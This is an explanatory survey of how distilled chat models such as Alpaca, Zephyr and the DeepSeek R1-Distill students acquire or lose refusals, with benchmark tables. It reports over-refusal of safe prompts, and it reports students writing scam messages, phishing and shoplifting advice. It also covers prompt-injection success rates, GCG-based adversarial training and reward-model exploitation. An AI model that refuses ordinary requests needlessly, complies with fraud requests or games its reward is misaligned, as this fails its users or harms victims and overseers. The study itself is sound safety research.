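Refusal is also probably not purely a matter of style. ChatGPT's refusals often began with nearly the same words, and a student model can learn those words from a few examples. Learning when to use them is harder, because it depends on what the user is asking for.

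### The same base model with different data

If student models learn to refuse from their training data, students of the same base model should behave differently when their data differ. Models trained by Wang and colleagues allow a rough test of this. The researchers gave each model hateful prompts from ToxiGen, let it write up to 512 tokens, and used a classifier to label the output.

| Training data for LLaMA 7B | Main source of the answers | Toxic outputs |
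|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 85.4% |
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3, a base model | 89.0% |
| Code-Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 84.3% |
| Baize | ChatGPT | 77.2% |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 63.2% |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT | 5.5% |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 3.9% |

GPT4-Alpaca keeps Alpaca's instructions but replaces the answers with GPT-4's. This change of teacher reduced toxic outputs from 63.2% to 3.9%. GPT-4's answers were also about two and a half times as long, which may account for part of the reduction.

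However, training on a safe model's answers does not ensure a safe student. ChatGPT wrote the answers in both Baize and ShareGPT, yet the student trained on Baize was toxic 14 times as often as the one trained on ShareGPT. ChatGPT also wrote the user's side of the conversation in Baize, while ShareGPT's prompts came from real users, some of whom presumably asked for things that ChatGPT refused to do.

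ChatGPT produced toxic text for 27.7% of the prompts, five times as often as its 7B ShareGPT student. Wang and colleagues suspected that their student models had overfitted to refusals and refused anything even moderately toxic, while OpenAI's models balanced refusal against helpfulness. They did not check this by testing for over-refusal.

The results by group suggest that students may copy a teacher's weaknesses too. The 7B ShareGPT student wrote toxic text for 26.0% of prompts about women and 21.6% of those about people with physical disabilities, but for none about Asian, Black or Jewish people. ChatGPT also did worst on women and physical disability, at 84.0% and 78.0%. But hostile prompts about these two groups may be harder for any model to recognise, and physical disability no longer stood out in the 13B student's results.

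This evidence is indirect because neither team counted the refusals in its data. Gudibande and colleagues sorted a sample of 50 ShareGPT queries by type, such as coding or brainstorming, but did not record how many ChatGPT had refused. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) notes that refusals in training data strongly affect a model's safety, but that little is known about what such datasets contain because most are proprietary. Developers may also remove refusals, as Zephyr's developers did with UltraChat, another set of ChatGPT conversations.

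### Harmful requests and polite answers

Neither toxicity test includes requests for help with a crime, so a student model could do well on both and still explain how to commit a burglary.

When Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked Alpaca 7B how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, its answer was to choose the items in advance, distract the employees and plan an escape route. Because such an answer contains no abusive language, they argued in *BeaverTails* for judging the question and answer together.

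On 140 harmful prompts in 14 categories, Alpaca 7B and 13B gave safe answers less often than Vicuna 7B, a LLaMA model trained on ShareGPT conversations. Vicuna was about as safe as gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

*Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) found a similar difference on 24,250 questions, using the newer Llama 2 7B as the base model for both students. The student trained on Alpaca data scored 56.70 for overall safety, and the one trained on ShareGPT conversations scored 77.73. GPT-3.5-turbo did the scoring and might favour refusals written in its own style, but Ji and colleagues' human annotators also rated Vicuna safer than Alpaca.

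ShareGPT data therefore has an advantage on harmful requests as well as toxicity. But the two datasets differ in many other ways, such as answer length and range of topics, so showing that refusals cause this advantage would require an experiment that adds only refusals.

### Adding refusals to Alpaca's data

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues ran that experiment in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (September 2023). They drew 2,000 questions from a dataset in which people had tried to provoke a model into harmful answers. They used GPT-3.5-turbo to turn each question into an instruction, so that a question about breaking into a house became a request for a step-by-step guide. The model also wrote a safe response to each question, usually a refusal. These safety data were distilled from an OpenAI model too, but this time the researchers had chosen prompts that it would mostly refuse.

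They mixed 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 of these examples with 20,000 from a cleaned version of Alpaca's data. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B, a base model from another developer, on each mixture. To save computation, they used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

When trained without safety examples, the LLaMA 7B student gave unsafe responses to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. They measured the effect of adding safety examples with a model they had trained to rate harmfulness from 0 to 4. Average harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000, or 2.4% to 4.8% of the training set. Scores from OpenAI's moderation service followed the same pattern, as did the results for the other two base models.

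The harmfulness rater also rated ordinary helpful answers as harmful because it was trained only on attempts to provoke harm. Bianchi and colleagues trained a second version with 2,000 harmless examples added and found the same pattern of results.

Training the student to refuse barely reduced its measured capability. With 2,000 safety examples, accuracy fell from 77.16% to 77.09% on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), from 34.8% to 34.6% on OpenBookQA (elementary science) and from 79.65% to 79.33% on PIQA (everyday physical reasoning). ChatGPT, as judge, rated the student's answers above those of text-davinci-003 33.00% of the time, up from 30.17%, a difference within the margin of error.

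None of those tests contains harmless requests that look dangerous. The student trained with 2,000 safety examples refused more than half of 50 such prompts from an early version of XSTest. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the training data contained too few harmless requests with alarming words for the student to learn to tell them from dangerous ones.

In another test, they turned hateful instructions into questions beginning "Do you think that". Even the student trained without safety examples usually rejected the hateful claim when asked for its opinion, but it would write an argument for the same claim when instructed to. Testing only for opinions would therefore have missed the problem.

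### How far copied refusals generalise

The models Bianchi and colleagues trained refused many malicious instructions that were not in their training data, so they had learned more than a list of forbidden prompts. But small changes in wording could matter. Models trained on the original questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the same questions rewritten as instructions. A half-and-half mixture worked about as well as instructions alone.

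Student models also copy bad refusals. Bianchi and colleagues examined MPT-7b-chat, an open model whose training data included HH-RLHF, a set of human ratings of a model's conversations. In many of those conversations, the assistant evades a harmful question by claiming not to understand it. MPT-7b-chat often did the same, asking the user to rephrase harmful requests. Its average harmfulness on malicious instructions was 1.65, compared with 1.22 for the LLaMA student trained with 500 safety examples. Guanaco, a LLaMA model trained on conversations written by volunteers, gave unsafe answers to 24 of 50 malicious instructions. It often warned that something might be illegal and then suggested ways to do it.

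A more recent experiment shows more clearly how unevenly copied refusals generalise. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned newer base models on 1,024 Alpaca examples and 256 of Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples. They standardised the refusals as a stock sentence, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", followed by an explanation. The fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B model complied with 2% of requests from AdvBench, 11% from JailbreakBench, 25% from HarmBench and 27% from SORRY-Bench.

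Kim and Kim used the same judge model throughout, so a change of judge cannot explain the spread. Part of the spread comes from differences between the benchmarks, since SORRY-Bench includes topics that many developers allow. The copied refusals worked almost perfectly on AdvBench, whose commands closely resemble the safety examples. A developer who tested only on AdvBench would have greatly overestimated how far the refusals generalised.

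The same student fully answered only 39% of XSTest's safe prompts. Safety examples made up 20% of its training data, more than twice the largest share that Bianchi and colleagues tried. This high share probably made over-refusal worse. The judge also did not accept partial answers.

Kim and Kim then changed the form of the refusals and kept the harmful requests the same:

| Form of the safety answers (Llama 3.1 8B) | Safe XSTest prompts answered | AdvBench compliance | HarmBench compliance |
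|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal and explanation | 39% | 2% | 25% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 3% | 31% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 2% | 25% |

Removing the stock sentence nearly doubled the share of safe prompts that the student answered. Compliance did not increase on AdvBench or HarmBench, but it rose from 2% to 6% on MaliciousInstruct, a smaller set of harmful requests.

The repetition itself seems to be part of the reason the student fails to answer safe prompts. When Kim and Kim opened every explanation with "Thank you for asking!" instead of a refusal, the student answered only 44% of the safe prompts. When they used 15 differently worded refusals instead of one stock sentence, it answered 55%.

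They also tested whether students learn to associate the stock sentence with particular words. They trained five students, each with the sentence added only to answers about requests containing one word: "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot". They then tested each student on 50 harmless requests per word. The "shoot" student answered 72% of the harmless requests containing "shoot", while the other four answered 88% to 90%. The effect was much weaker for "kill", where the student trained on that word answered 76% and the others answered 80% to 86%. The difference between 76% and 80% is only two of the 50 requests.

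## Zephyr: a chat model trained without safety data

How often the LLaMA students of 2023 refused depended on what their teachers' answers happened to contain. For Zephyr-7B, a small chat model released in October 2023, Hugging Face deliberately removed some of the teacher's cautious answers. It released the training data and code with the model, so the training process is easy to reconstruct.

The developers started from Mistral 7B, a base model from Mistral AI. They trained it with SFT on about 200,000 dialogues written by ChatGPT, then with DPO on preference pairs from about 64,000 prompts, using GPT-4 to judge which answer was better. No human labelled any data for the project, and a training run typically took two to four hours on 16 GPUs.

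### SFT on filtered ChatGPT dialogues

The dialogues came from UltraChat, a dataset that Ding, Chen and colleagues introduced in *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (2023). They generated its 1,468,352 dialogues by having two copies of ChatGPT talk to each other, with one playing the user. The opening lines were questions about everyday topics and well-known people and things, requests for writing, and tasks based on existing web text.

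Harmful requests were probably rare in UltraChat from the start, because no real users wrote its prompts and none of its three kinds of opening line was meant to provoke a refusal. Such requests were probably rare in Baize too, and the LLaMA student trained on it was far more toxic than the one trained on ShareGPT conversations.

Tunstall and colleagues first trained Mistral 7B on all of UltraChat. The model made capitalisation mistakes and often began its answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when the question was how to clean a car. They corrected the capitalisation errors, which affected about 5% of the data, and filtered out the unwanted replies, leaving about 200,000 dialogues, or 14% of the original.

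Their paper gives only that one phrase as an example and does not break down the 1.27 million missing dialogues by reason. The phrase is a disclaimer unrelated to harmful requests. But ChatGPT often used similar disclaimers when it refused a request, so a filter for them would probably have removed some refusals too.

The developers described the filtering more broadly on the model card for Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-beta*. They wrote that "removing the in-built alignment of these datasets boosted performance on MT Bench", a test of chat quality, and made the model more helpful. They also warned that the model "is likely to generate problematic text when prompted to do so".

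The card does not show that refusals lower a model's MT-Bench score, because it gives no score for a model trained in the same way on unfiltered data. An earlier version, Zephyr-7B-α, scored 6.88 and the final one 7.34, but the card does not attribute the difference to filtering. Removing irrelevant disclaimers from advice about cars would make a model more helpful regardless of any change in its refusals. Bianchi and colleagues' student model also lost almost no capability when it learned to refuse.

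### Preference pairs with no score for harm

For the second stage, the developers used the dataset from *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023). It has 63,967 prompts from six existing datasets, including 20,000 from ShareGPT and 10,000 from UltraChat. Four models drawn at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from Alpaca 7B to GPT-4, answered each prompt. GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

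Tunstall and colleagues used these scores to pair answers. For each prompt, they labeled the answer with the highest average score as preferred and one of the other three, picked at random, as rejected.

None of the four scores measures harm. Cui and colleagues deliberately left out safety conversations and warned that models trained on the data could still behave toxically or unethically if prompted to. Some harmful requests probably got in anyway, because real users wrote the ShareGPT prompts. If a user asked for a phishing email, for example, Alpaca 7B might write it while Llama 2 Chat, another model in the pool, refused. GPT-4 would score both answers on helpfulness and instruction-following, and the refusal could easily lose. Training on that pair would then teach the student not to refuse.

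*Helpful or Safe?* (2026) examined which values the UltraFeedback labels reflect by rescoring 500 random pairs with three other models. Two general-purpose scorers agreed with the labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs. The third, trained to score safety, agreed on only 45.2%. If the labels favoured safer answers, its agreement should have been above the 50% expected by chance.

This is weak evidence that the labels favour harmful answers. Most of the 500 prompts were presumably harmless, and a safety scorer's preference between two harmless answers may mean little. But it suggests that a student would learn little about safety from these pairs.

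### The DPO objective

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the assumption that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$. The larger the difference in reward between two answers, the more likely a judge is to prefer the better one:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

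Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback tries to find a model that earns a high average reward without moving too far from a reference model, usually the model after SFT. It does this by maximising the reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. The best possible model, $p^*$, satisfies

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

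where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Tunstall and colleagues' paper misprints this formula, leaving out the logarithm in front of the ratio. Their training objective includes it, so the mistake did not affect Zephyr. A ratio of probabilities is never negative, but the logarithm makes the first term negative for an answer that has become less likely, zero for one that is as likely as before and positive for one that has become more likely.

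$Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. Replacing $p^*$ with the student being trained, $p_S$, gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_S(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_S(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

The $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the preference pairs. For Zephyr, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model after SFT. The first term inside the brackets is the student's implied reward for the preferred answer, and the second is the one for the rejected answer. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between them into a probability that the preferred answer wins, and the loss is small when that probability is close to 1. The constant $\beta$, which Tunstall and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how far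 the student has to move from the reference model for a given difference in reward. A smaller $\beta$ allows more movement.

### A worked example from the model card

Hugging Face reported that at the end of training, the implied rewards on held-out pairs averaged −4.52 for the preferred answers and −8.32 for the rejected ones, a margin of 3.80.

Dividing the rewards by $\beta$ gives log-ratios of −45.2 and −83.2. Both are negative, so Zephyr had become less likely than the SFT model to write either answer. If each answer is 300 tokens long, the preferred answer became about 14% less likely per token and the rejected one about 24%. DPO allows the preferred answer to become less likely as long as the rejected answer's likelihood falls by a larger factor.

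Before DPO begins, the student and the reference model are identical, so both rewards are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. For a pair with a margin of 3.80, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma(3.80) = \log\!\big(1 + e^{-3.80}\big) \approx 0.022.$$

If the student ranks a pair wrongly by the same margin, the loss is about 3.82. Zephyr ranked 78% of the held-out pairs correctly, but the losses on the rest were large enough to bring the average to 0.75, higher than before DPO began. The training loss had fallen to about 0.005. This is severe overfitting, as Tunstall and colleagues acknowledged, but it did not lower Zephyr's scores on chat benchmarks. Their best model was trained for three passes through the preference data.

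The loss uses only the two models' probabilities for each answer and a label for which one was preferred, so it doesn't depend on whether an answer is harmful. If the preferred answer is a phishing email and the rejected one is a refusal, a margin of 3.80 means the student has learned to favour the email. If the labels were swapped, the same formula would train the student to refuse. Keeping the student close to the reference model doesn't help either, because Zephyr's reference model had no safety training to preserve.

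### MT-Bench scores and two harmful prompts

MT-Bench consists of two-turn conversations in eight areas, including writing, roleplay, mathematics and coding, and GPT-4 rates the answers from 1 to 10. Zephyr scored 7.34, compared with 6.86 for Llama 2 Chat 70B, a model ten times its size that Meta had trained with large amounts of human feedback. The larger model did slightly better on AlpacaEval, another chat benchmark, where it won 92.66% of comparisons against an older OpenAI model and Zephyr won 90.60%.

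Preference training accounted for part of Zephyr's score. In a separate comparison by Tunstall and colleagues, a model with only SFT scored 6.64 on MT-Bench, and adding one pass of DPO raised this to 7.00. But GPT-4 scored both the benchmark answers and the preference data, and the researchers noted that it tends to favour models distilled from it.

None of MT-Bench's eight areas tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. Tunstall and colleagues wrote that their work "does not consider safety considerations of the models", such as harmful outputs or illegal advice. They reported no safety benchmark results, but their appendix shows how the model responded to two prompts before and after DPO.

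One prompt asked the model to "roast" the user. The SFT model mocked the user's taste in music, sense of humour and cooking. After DPO, the model offered "constructive criticism" instead, with advice on creativity, communication and time management. The other prompt asked for a scam text message. The SFT model wrote one promising $50,000 in exchange for bank details. The DPO model wrote one about a free iPhone that also asked for bank details, but added a disclaimer that the message was fake and for educational purposes.

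Two prompts are too few to measure anything, and someone who asks for a roast presumably wants to be insulted. After DPO, though, the model was more polite but still wrote the scam, and SORRY-Bench's judge would count that response as compliance despite the disclaimer.

Zephyr also produced more toxic text than a comparable model in a later evaluation. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* reports an expected maximum toxicity of 0.358 for Zephyr on German, English, Spanish and French prompts, compared with 0.217 for Tülu 2 DPO 7B, an open model of the same size from the Allen Institute for AI. Tülu 2 7B without DPO scored 0.232, so preference training had little effect on Tülu's toxicity. The two families differ in base model and SFT data, so the comparison does not show what made Zephyr more toxic.

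### Zephyr on HarmBench

Mazeika and colleagues included Zephyr in their HarmBench comparison in February 2024. They tested many ways of disguising a harmful request, but the results below are for direct requests.

| Model | Short requests | Requests with context | Copyrighted text | All text requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 83.0% | 86.0% | 11.0% | 65.8% |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
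| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 0.5% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 2.8% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 0.0% | 9.0% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 16.5% | 43.0% | 9.0% | 21.3% |
| R2D2 (safety-trained) | 1.0% | 48.0% | 7.0% | 14.2% |

Zephyr complied with more of the short requests than any other model in the comparison, followed by SOLAR 10.7B-Instruct at 74.0%. Llama 2 Chat 70B, which Zephyr had beaten on MT-Bench, complied with none of them. Mazeika and colleagues suspected that smaller models cannot reproduce copyrighted texts, so Zephyr's low rate on those requests is not a sign of caution.

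Zephyr's size does not explain the result, because Llama 2 Chat 7B is just as small and complied with none of the short requests. Zephyr's compliance rate on those requests was 66.5 percentage points higher than that of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which wrote the UltraChat dialogues that Zephyr learned to converse from. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused most of the requests, but Zephyr learned almost none of its refusals. The version of GPT-3.5 Turbo in the table may be newer than the one that wrote the dialogues.

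Zephyr started from a base model, and neither stage of its documented training included safety data, so it was apparently never trained for safety. The SFT model might have learned a few refusals from ChatGPT, and DPO might then have weakened them, but testing this would require a HarmBench result for the SFT model too.

### A safety-trained version

The last row of the table shows Zephyr 7B + R2D2, the closest thing to a Zephyr with safety training. Mazeika and colleagues used Zephyr's code and UltraChat to train it from the base model Mistral 7B, not from the finished Zephyr.

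R2D2 trains a model against an automated attack called GCG, which searches for text that makes a harmful answer more likely. The researchers kept a pool of 180 harmful prompts and let the attack keep improving them as the model learned. At each step, they combined three losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{-\log\big(1 - p_S(t \mid x)\big)}_{\text{away from compliance}} \; \underbrace{-\log p_S(r \mid x)}_{\text{towards refusal}} \; + \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}.$$

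The first term makes the model less likely to write $t$, the compliant text the attack targets. The second makes it more likely to write $r$, a fixed refusal. The third is the ordinary SFT loss on UltraChat, which keeps the model useful in conversation. Training took 500 steps, or 16 hours on eight GPUs.

The resulting model complied with 1.0% of the short requests, compared with 83.0% for Zephyr. Its refusals generalised less well to requests with context, where it still complied with 48.0%. Unlike Zephyr, it was not trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, which could explain some of the difference.

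R2D2 scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.34 for Zephyr and 6.64 for Tunstall and colleagues' SFT-only model. The SFT-only model is the fairer comparison because, like R2D2, it had not been through DPO. Even that comparison is rough, because different teams trained and tested the two models. R2D2 may also over-refuse, given that Kim and Kim's student models answered fewer safe prompts when they learned a stock refusal.

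### The reason for leaving safety out

Tunstall and colleagues wrote that they left safety out because distillation relies on the outputs of publicly available models, and synthetic data for safety is harder to curate. They called safety an important subject for future work.

A safety preference pair needs both a refusal and a harmful answer, and a well-trained commercial model will usually produce only the refusal. Training a student model on those refusals can also make it refuse harmless requests, as happened with Bianchi and colleagues' student model.

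But the difficulty seems smaller than Tunstall and colleagues suggest. Bianchi and colleagues had produced effective safety examples with GPT-3.5-turbo, the same model that wrote UltraChat. Adding safety examples to Zephyr's 200,000 dialogues in the proportion that worked for Bianchi and colleagues would take roughly 5,000 to 10,000 examples. Their paper appeared only a month before Zephyr's, so Tunstall and colleagues may not have known about it.

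Zephyr's developers could also have built preference pairs for safety. UltraFeedback's pool of models already included Llama 2 Chat, which refuses most harmful requests, and Alpaca 7B, which often complies. Sending harmful requests to both and asking GPT-4 to score the answers for harm would have produced usable pairs. Tunstall and colleagues wrote, beneath the scam example, that adding red-teaming examples (prompts designed to provoke harmful answers) to the DPO stage would probably make the model safer. Refusals don't have to come from a teacher model, since R2D2's developers later used a single fixed refusal.

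The difficulty of curating safety data also doesn't explain why the developers published no harmful-compliance rate, since AdvBench was already available and quick to run. They more likely omitted both the rate and the safety data because they aimed to make a small model as helpful as possible. They chose their data and benchmarks for that purpose, and the benchmarks didn't penalize a model for writing scam messages on request.

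## The distilled DeepSeek-R1 models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. With it, DeepSeek released six students trained on data from R1, the R1-Distill models, which have 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Unlike Zephyr's developers, who left safety out on purpose, DeepSeek gave its teacher model safety training, but only after collecting the data that it later used to train the students. Five of the students started from base models. The largest started from a chat model that already refused many harmful requests, so it is the only one that could have lost safety training.

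### A safety stage that came after the data

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1* how they trained the teacher. They fine-tuned a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers in mathematics, code, science and logic. They sampled several answers per problem from the resulting checkpoint, over a large set of problems, and kept the correct ones. They added general examples, fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base again on the combined dataset, and finished with a second stage of reinforcement learning.

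Only the second stage included a reward for safety. The researchers trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, and it scored the whole response, including the reasoning. The questions for this stage included 12,000 about harmlessness. The helpfulness and safety rewards applied only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer training with them tended to make the model exploit flaws in the reward models.

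DeepSeek reused the combined dataset to fine-tune each student for two to three passes, using SFT and no reinforcement learning. The paper describes the examples as generated with DeepSeek-R1, but its account of the data shows that the reasoning examples came from the checkpoint before the safety stage. Those examples therefore could not have passed on anything the finished teacher learned about refusing in that stage.

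| Type of example | Number | Share of examples | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 49.1% | 6,094 |
| Code | 211,129 | 26.2% | 7,436 |
| General | 177,812 | 22.1% | 1,420 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 1.3% | 2,739 |
| Science | 10,124 | 1.3% | 4,929 |

Any refusals in the dataset are probably among the general examples. Some of these came from the SFT data of DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, which refuses some harmful requests. Guo and colleagues mention writing, factual questions, translation and role-play, but no safety examples. The general examples are also short, making up 22% of the dataset but only about 6% of its tokens, so a few refusals among them would contribute little to a loss averaged over tokens.

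DeepSeek reported the students' results on mathematics, science and coding benchmarks. The smallest student solved 83.9% of the problems in MATH-500, compared with 74.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The safety results in the same paper are for the teacher. It gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of 1,120 questions DeepSeek wrote, compared with 17.6% for DeepSeek-V3. An external filter lowered the teacher's rate to 8.5%, but like the filter on Alpaca's demo, it isn't included with the downloaded weights.

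### Six starting checkpoints

Guo and colleagues list the exact model from which each student began.

| Student | Starting checkpoint | Safety training before distillation |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | None (base model) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | None (base model) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | None (base model) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | None (base model) |
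| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | None (base model) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Yes (chat model) |

Only the 70B student can show erosion of earlier safety training, because the other five apparently never had any. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) note in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that DeepSeek documents no safety training for the distilled models themselves. The other five may still have learned some refusals from the general examples.

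Other organisations often get the starting checkpoints wrong. NVIDIA's page for the 8B student names Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the chat version, as its base. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) lists an Instruct model as the base of each of the six students. DeepSeek trained the models, so its list is the better authority, and Tsatsos found the same base models on DeepSeek's model card for the four students from 7B to 32B. The mistake matters because the 8B student and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were trained by different companies from the same base model, so comparing them is not the before-and-after test it appears to be.

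### Llama 3.3 70B before and after distillation

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, compared the 70B student with Llama 3.3 70B, its true starting checkpoint. They used four tests with harmful tasks:

- AirBench has 5,694 requests in 314 risk categories, drawn from government regulations and company policies.
- The MITRE test has 377 requests for help with cyberattacks.
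- The code interpreter test has 500 tasks that try to get a model to write or run malicious code.
- The phishing test has 200 conversations in which the model is told to trick a simulated victim.

GPT-4o judged the responses. On AirBench, MITRE and the code interpreter test, a response counted as safe if it gave no information that helped with the harmful request.

| Safe responses | Llama 3.3 70B (starting checkpoint) | R1-Distill-Llama-70B (student) | DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) |
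|---|---|---|---|
| AirBench | 52.9% | 46.0% | 51.6% |
| MITRE | 27.1% | 22.3% | 7.4% |
| Code interpreter | 70.4% | 43.2% | 49.6% |
| Phishing | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The student was less safe than its starting checkpoint on all four tests, but the evidence is stronger for some tests than for others. If we treat the requests as random samples, the margin of error on the difference is about 2 percentage points for AirBench and 6 for MITRE and the code interpreter test. The falls of 6.9 points on AirBench and 27.2 on the code interpreter test are well outside those margins, but the fall of 4.8 points on MITRE is within its margin. The phishing result is based on only eight conversations in which Llama declined to attack, so safety had little room to fall on that test.

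DeepSeek trained only one such student, so these margins don't include variation between training runs. Fraser and colleagues found a nine-point difference between two runs of a much smaller model that differed only in random seed. A difference that large could explain the AirBench result but probably not the code interpreter result. A quarter of the distillation data, 211,129 examples, showed code being written on request, which might have weakened refusals most when the harmful request was also for code. Zhou and colleagues did not test that explanation.

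On MITRE, the student's compliance rose by 4.8 points during distillation, but the student still looks safer than its teacher because Llama started 19.7 points below DeepSeek-R1. After distillation, the student complied with 77.7% of the requests and the teacher with 92.6%, a difference of 14.9 points.

The effect of distillation on safety varied across AirBench's categories. The student's rate of safe responses was 11 points higher than Llama's in the hate and toxicity category, but more than 20 points lower in others, such as security risks and operational misuses. An average over AirBench therefore hides large changes in both directions, and a test of toxic language alone would have suggested that distillation made the model safer.

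The student also did better than Llama on WildGuard's jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request. It complied with 74.56% of them, compared with 82.11% for Llama. It did worse on prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in the model's input to try to override its instructions. Those attacks succeeded 39.04% of the time, compared with 25.09% for Llama. The jailbreak result contradicts Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that distillation lowered safety in all of their tests.

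A general increase in willingness to answer also does not explain why the student complied with more harmful requests than Llama. Llama fully answered 96.8% of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, and the student fully answered 94.8%, or five fewer.

### More detailed harmful answers

A harmful-compliance rate counts a vague answer and a detailed plan equally. To measure this difference, Zhou and colleagues took the AirBench requests that both the distilled student and Llama had answered unsafely, and scored the answers with two reward models trained to predict how helpful people would find a response. Both reward models scored the student's answers higher. The researchers found that reasoning models usually gave longer, more clearly structured explanations.

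They found a similar difference in the phishing conversations, where a grader scored each attacker's persuasion, rapport and argumentation from 0 to 5. The student averaged 1.96 and Llama 1.61, with the largest difference in rapport (1.68 against 1.09).

Neither result shows that the student's instructions would work better in practice. Reward models can favour answers that merely look thorough, and the phishing grader was Llama 3.3 itself. But a more capable student could plausibly be more useful to someone with a harmful aim.

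### The whole series on a Chinese benchmark

A model with 70 billion parameters is not small, and the five smaller students have a different training history. Zhang and colleagues, at the telecoms company China Unicom, tested all six on CHiSafetyBench, a Chinese-language benchmark. One part has multiple-choice questions about identifying risky content. The other has risky questions that a model should decline, and its three measures are the rates of refusals, responsible responses and harmful answers. Each cell below gives the Instruct model's result, then the student's.

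| Size | Risky content identified | Refused | Responsible response | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 51.5% / 54.4% | 59.0% / 59.0% | 49.2% / 47.1% | 15.8% / 7.1% |
| 7B | 70.0% / 66.5% | 64.2% / 60.5% | 62.2% / 49.0% | 7.1% / 3.0% |
| 8B | 69.2% / 76.5% | 60.7% / 59.4% | 44.7% / 50.8% | 3.7% / 3.0% |
| 14B | 91.6% / 81.9% | 63.9% / 59.4% | 63.7% / 50.5% | 0.0% / 1.3% |
| 32B | 87.7% / 82.1% | 63.7% / 62.9% | 63.3% / 52.7% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
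| 70B | 87.4% / 82.6% | 52.5% / 55.1% | 50.3% / 53.8% | 6.9% / 3.5% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the table that distillation generally reduced safety. But in the first five rows, the students were not trained from the checkpoints they are compared with. Those rows compare each student with a chat model of the same size, built from the same base model. The 14B and 32B students did worse than their counterparts on every measure. The 1.5B student gave harmful answers less than half as often as its counterpart, a chat model specialised in mathematics that was the most harmful of the twelve.

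The 7B and 8B distilled models refused fewer questions than the Instruct models but also gave fewer harmful answers. Many answers were neither refusals nor harmful, so a model that refuses less often does not always give more harmful answers.

The 70B row is a true before-and-after comparison, and it partly contradicts Zhou and colleagues. The student identified less of the risky content than Llama but gave half as many harmful answers. The reported percentages fit a set of 463 risky questions, so harmful answers fell from 32 to 16. Refusals rose by only 12, which could be chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Llama had seen little Chinese text in pretraining and that DeepSeek's partly Chinese data improved the student's understanding of the questions. If so, distillation could have weakened refusals in English while improving them in Chinese. The results could also disagree because AirBench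 and CHiSafetyBench cover different risks.

All six students refused fewer of the Chinese questions about discrimination than the Instruct models did. The 70B student's refusal rate on these questions fell from 25.9% to 19.8%, although the same student had improved on hate and toxicity on AirBench. Its gain on the Chinese risky questions came from the violations of values category, where its refusal rate rose from 72.2% to 81.2%.

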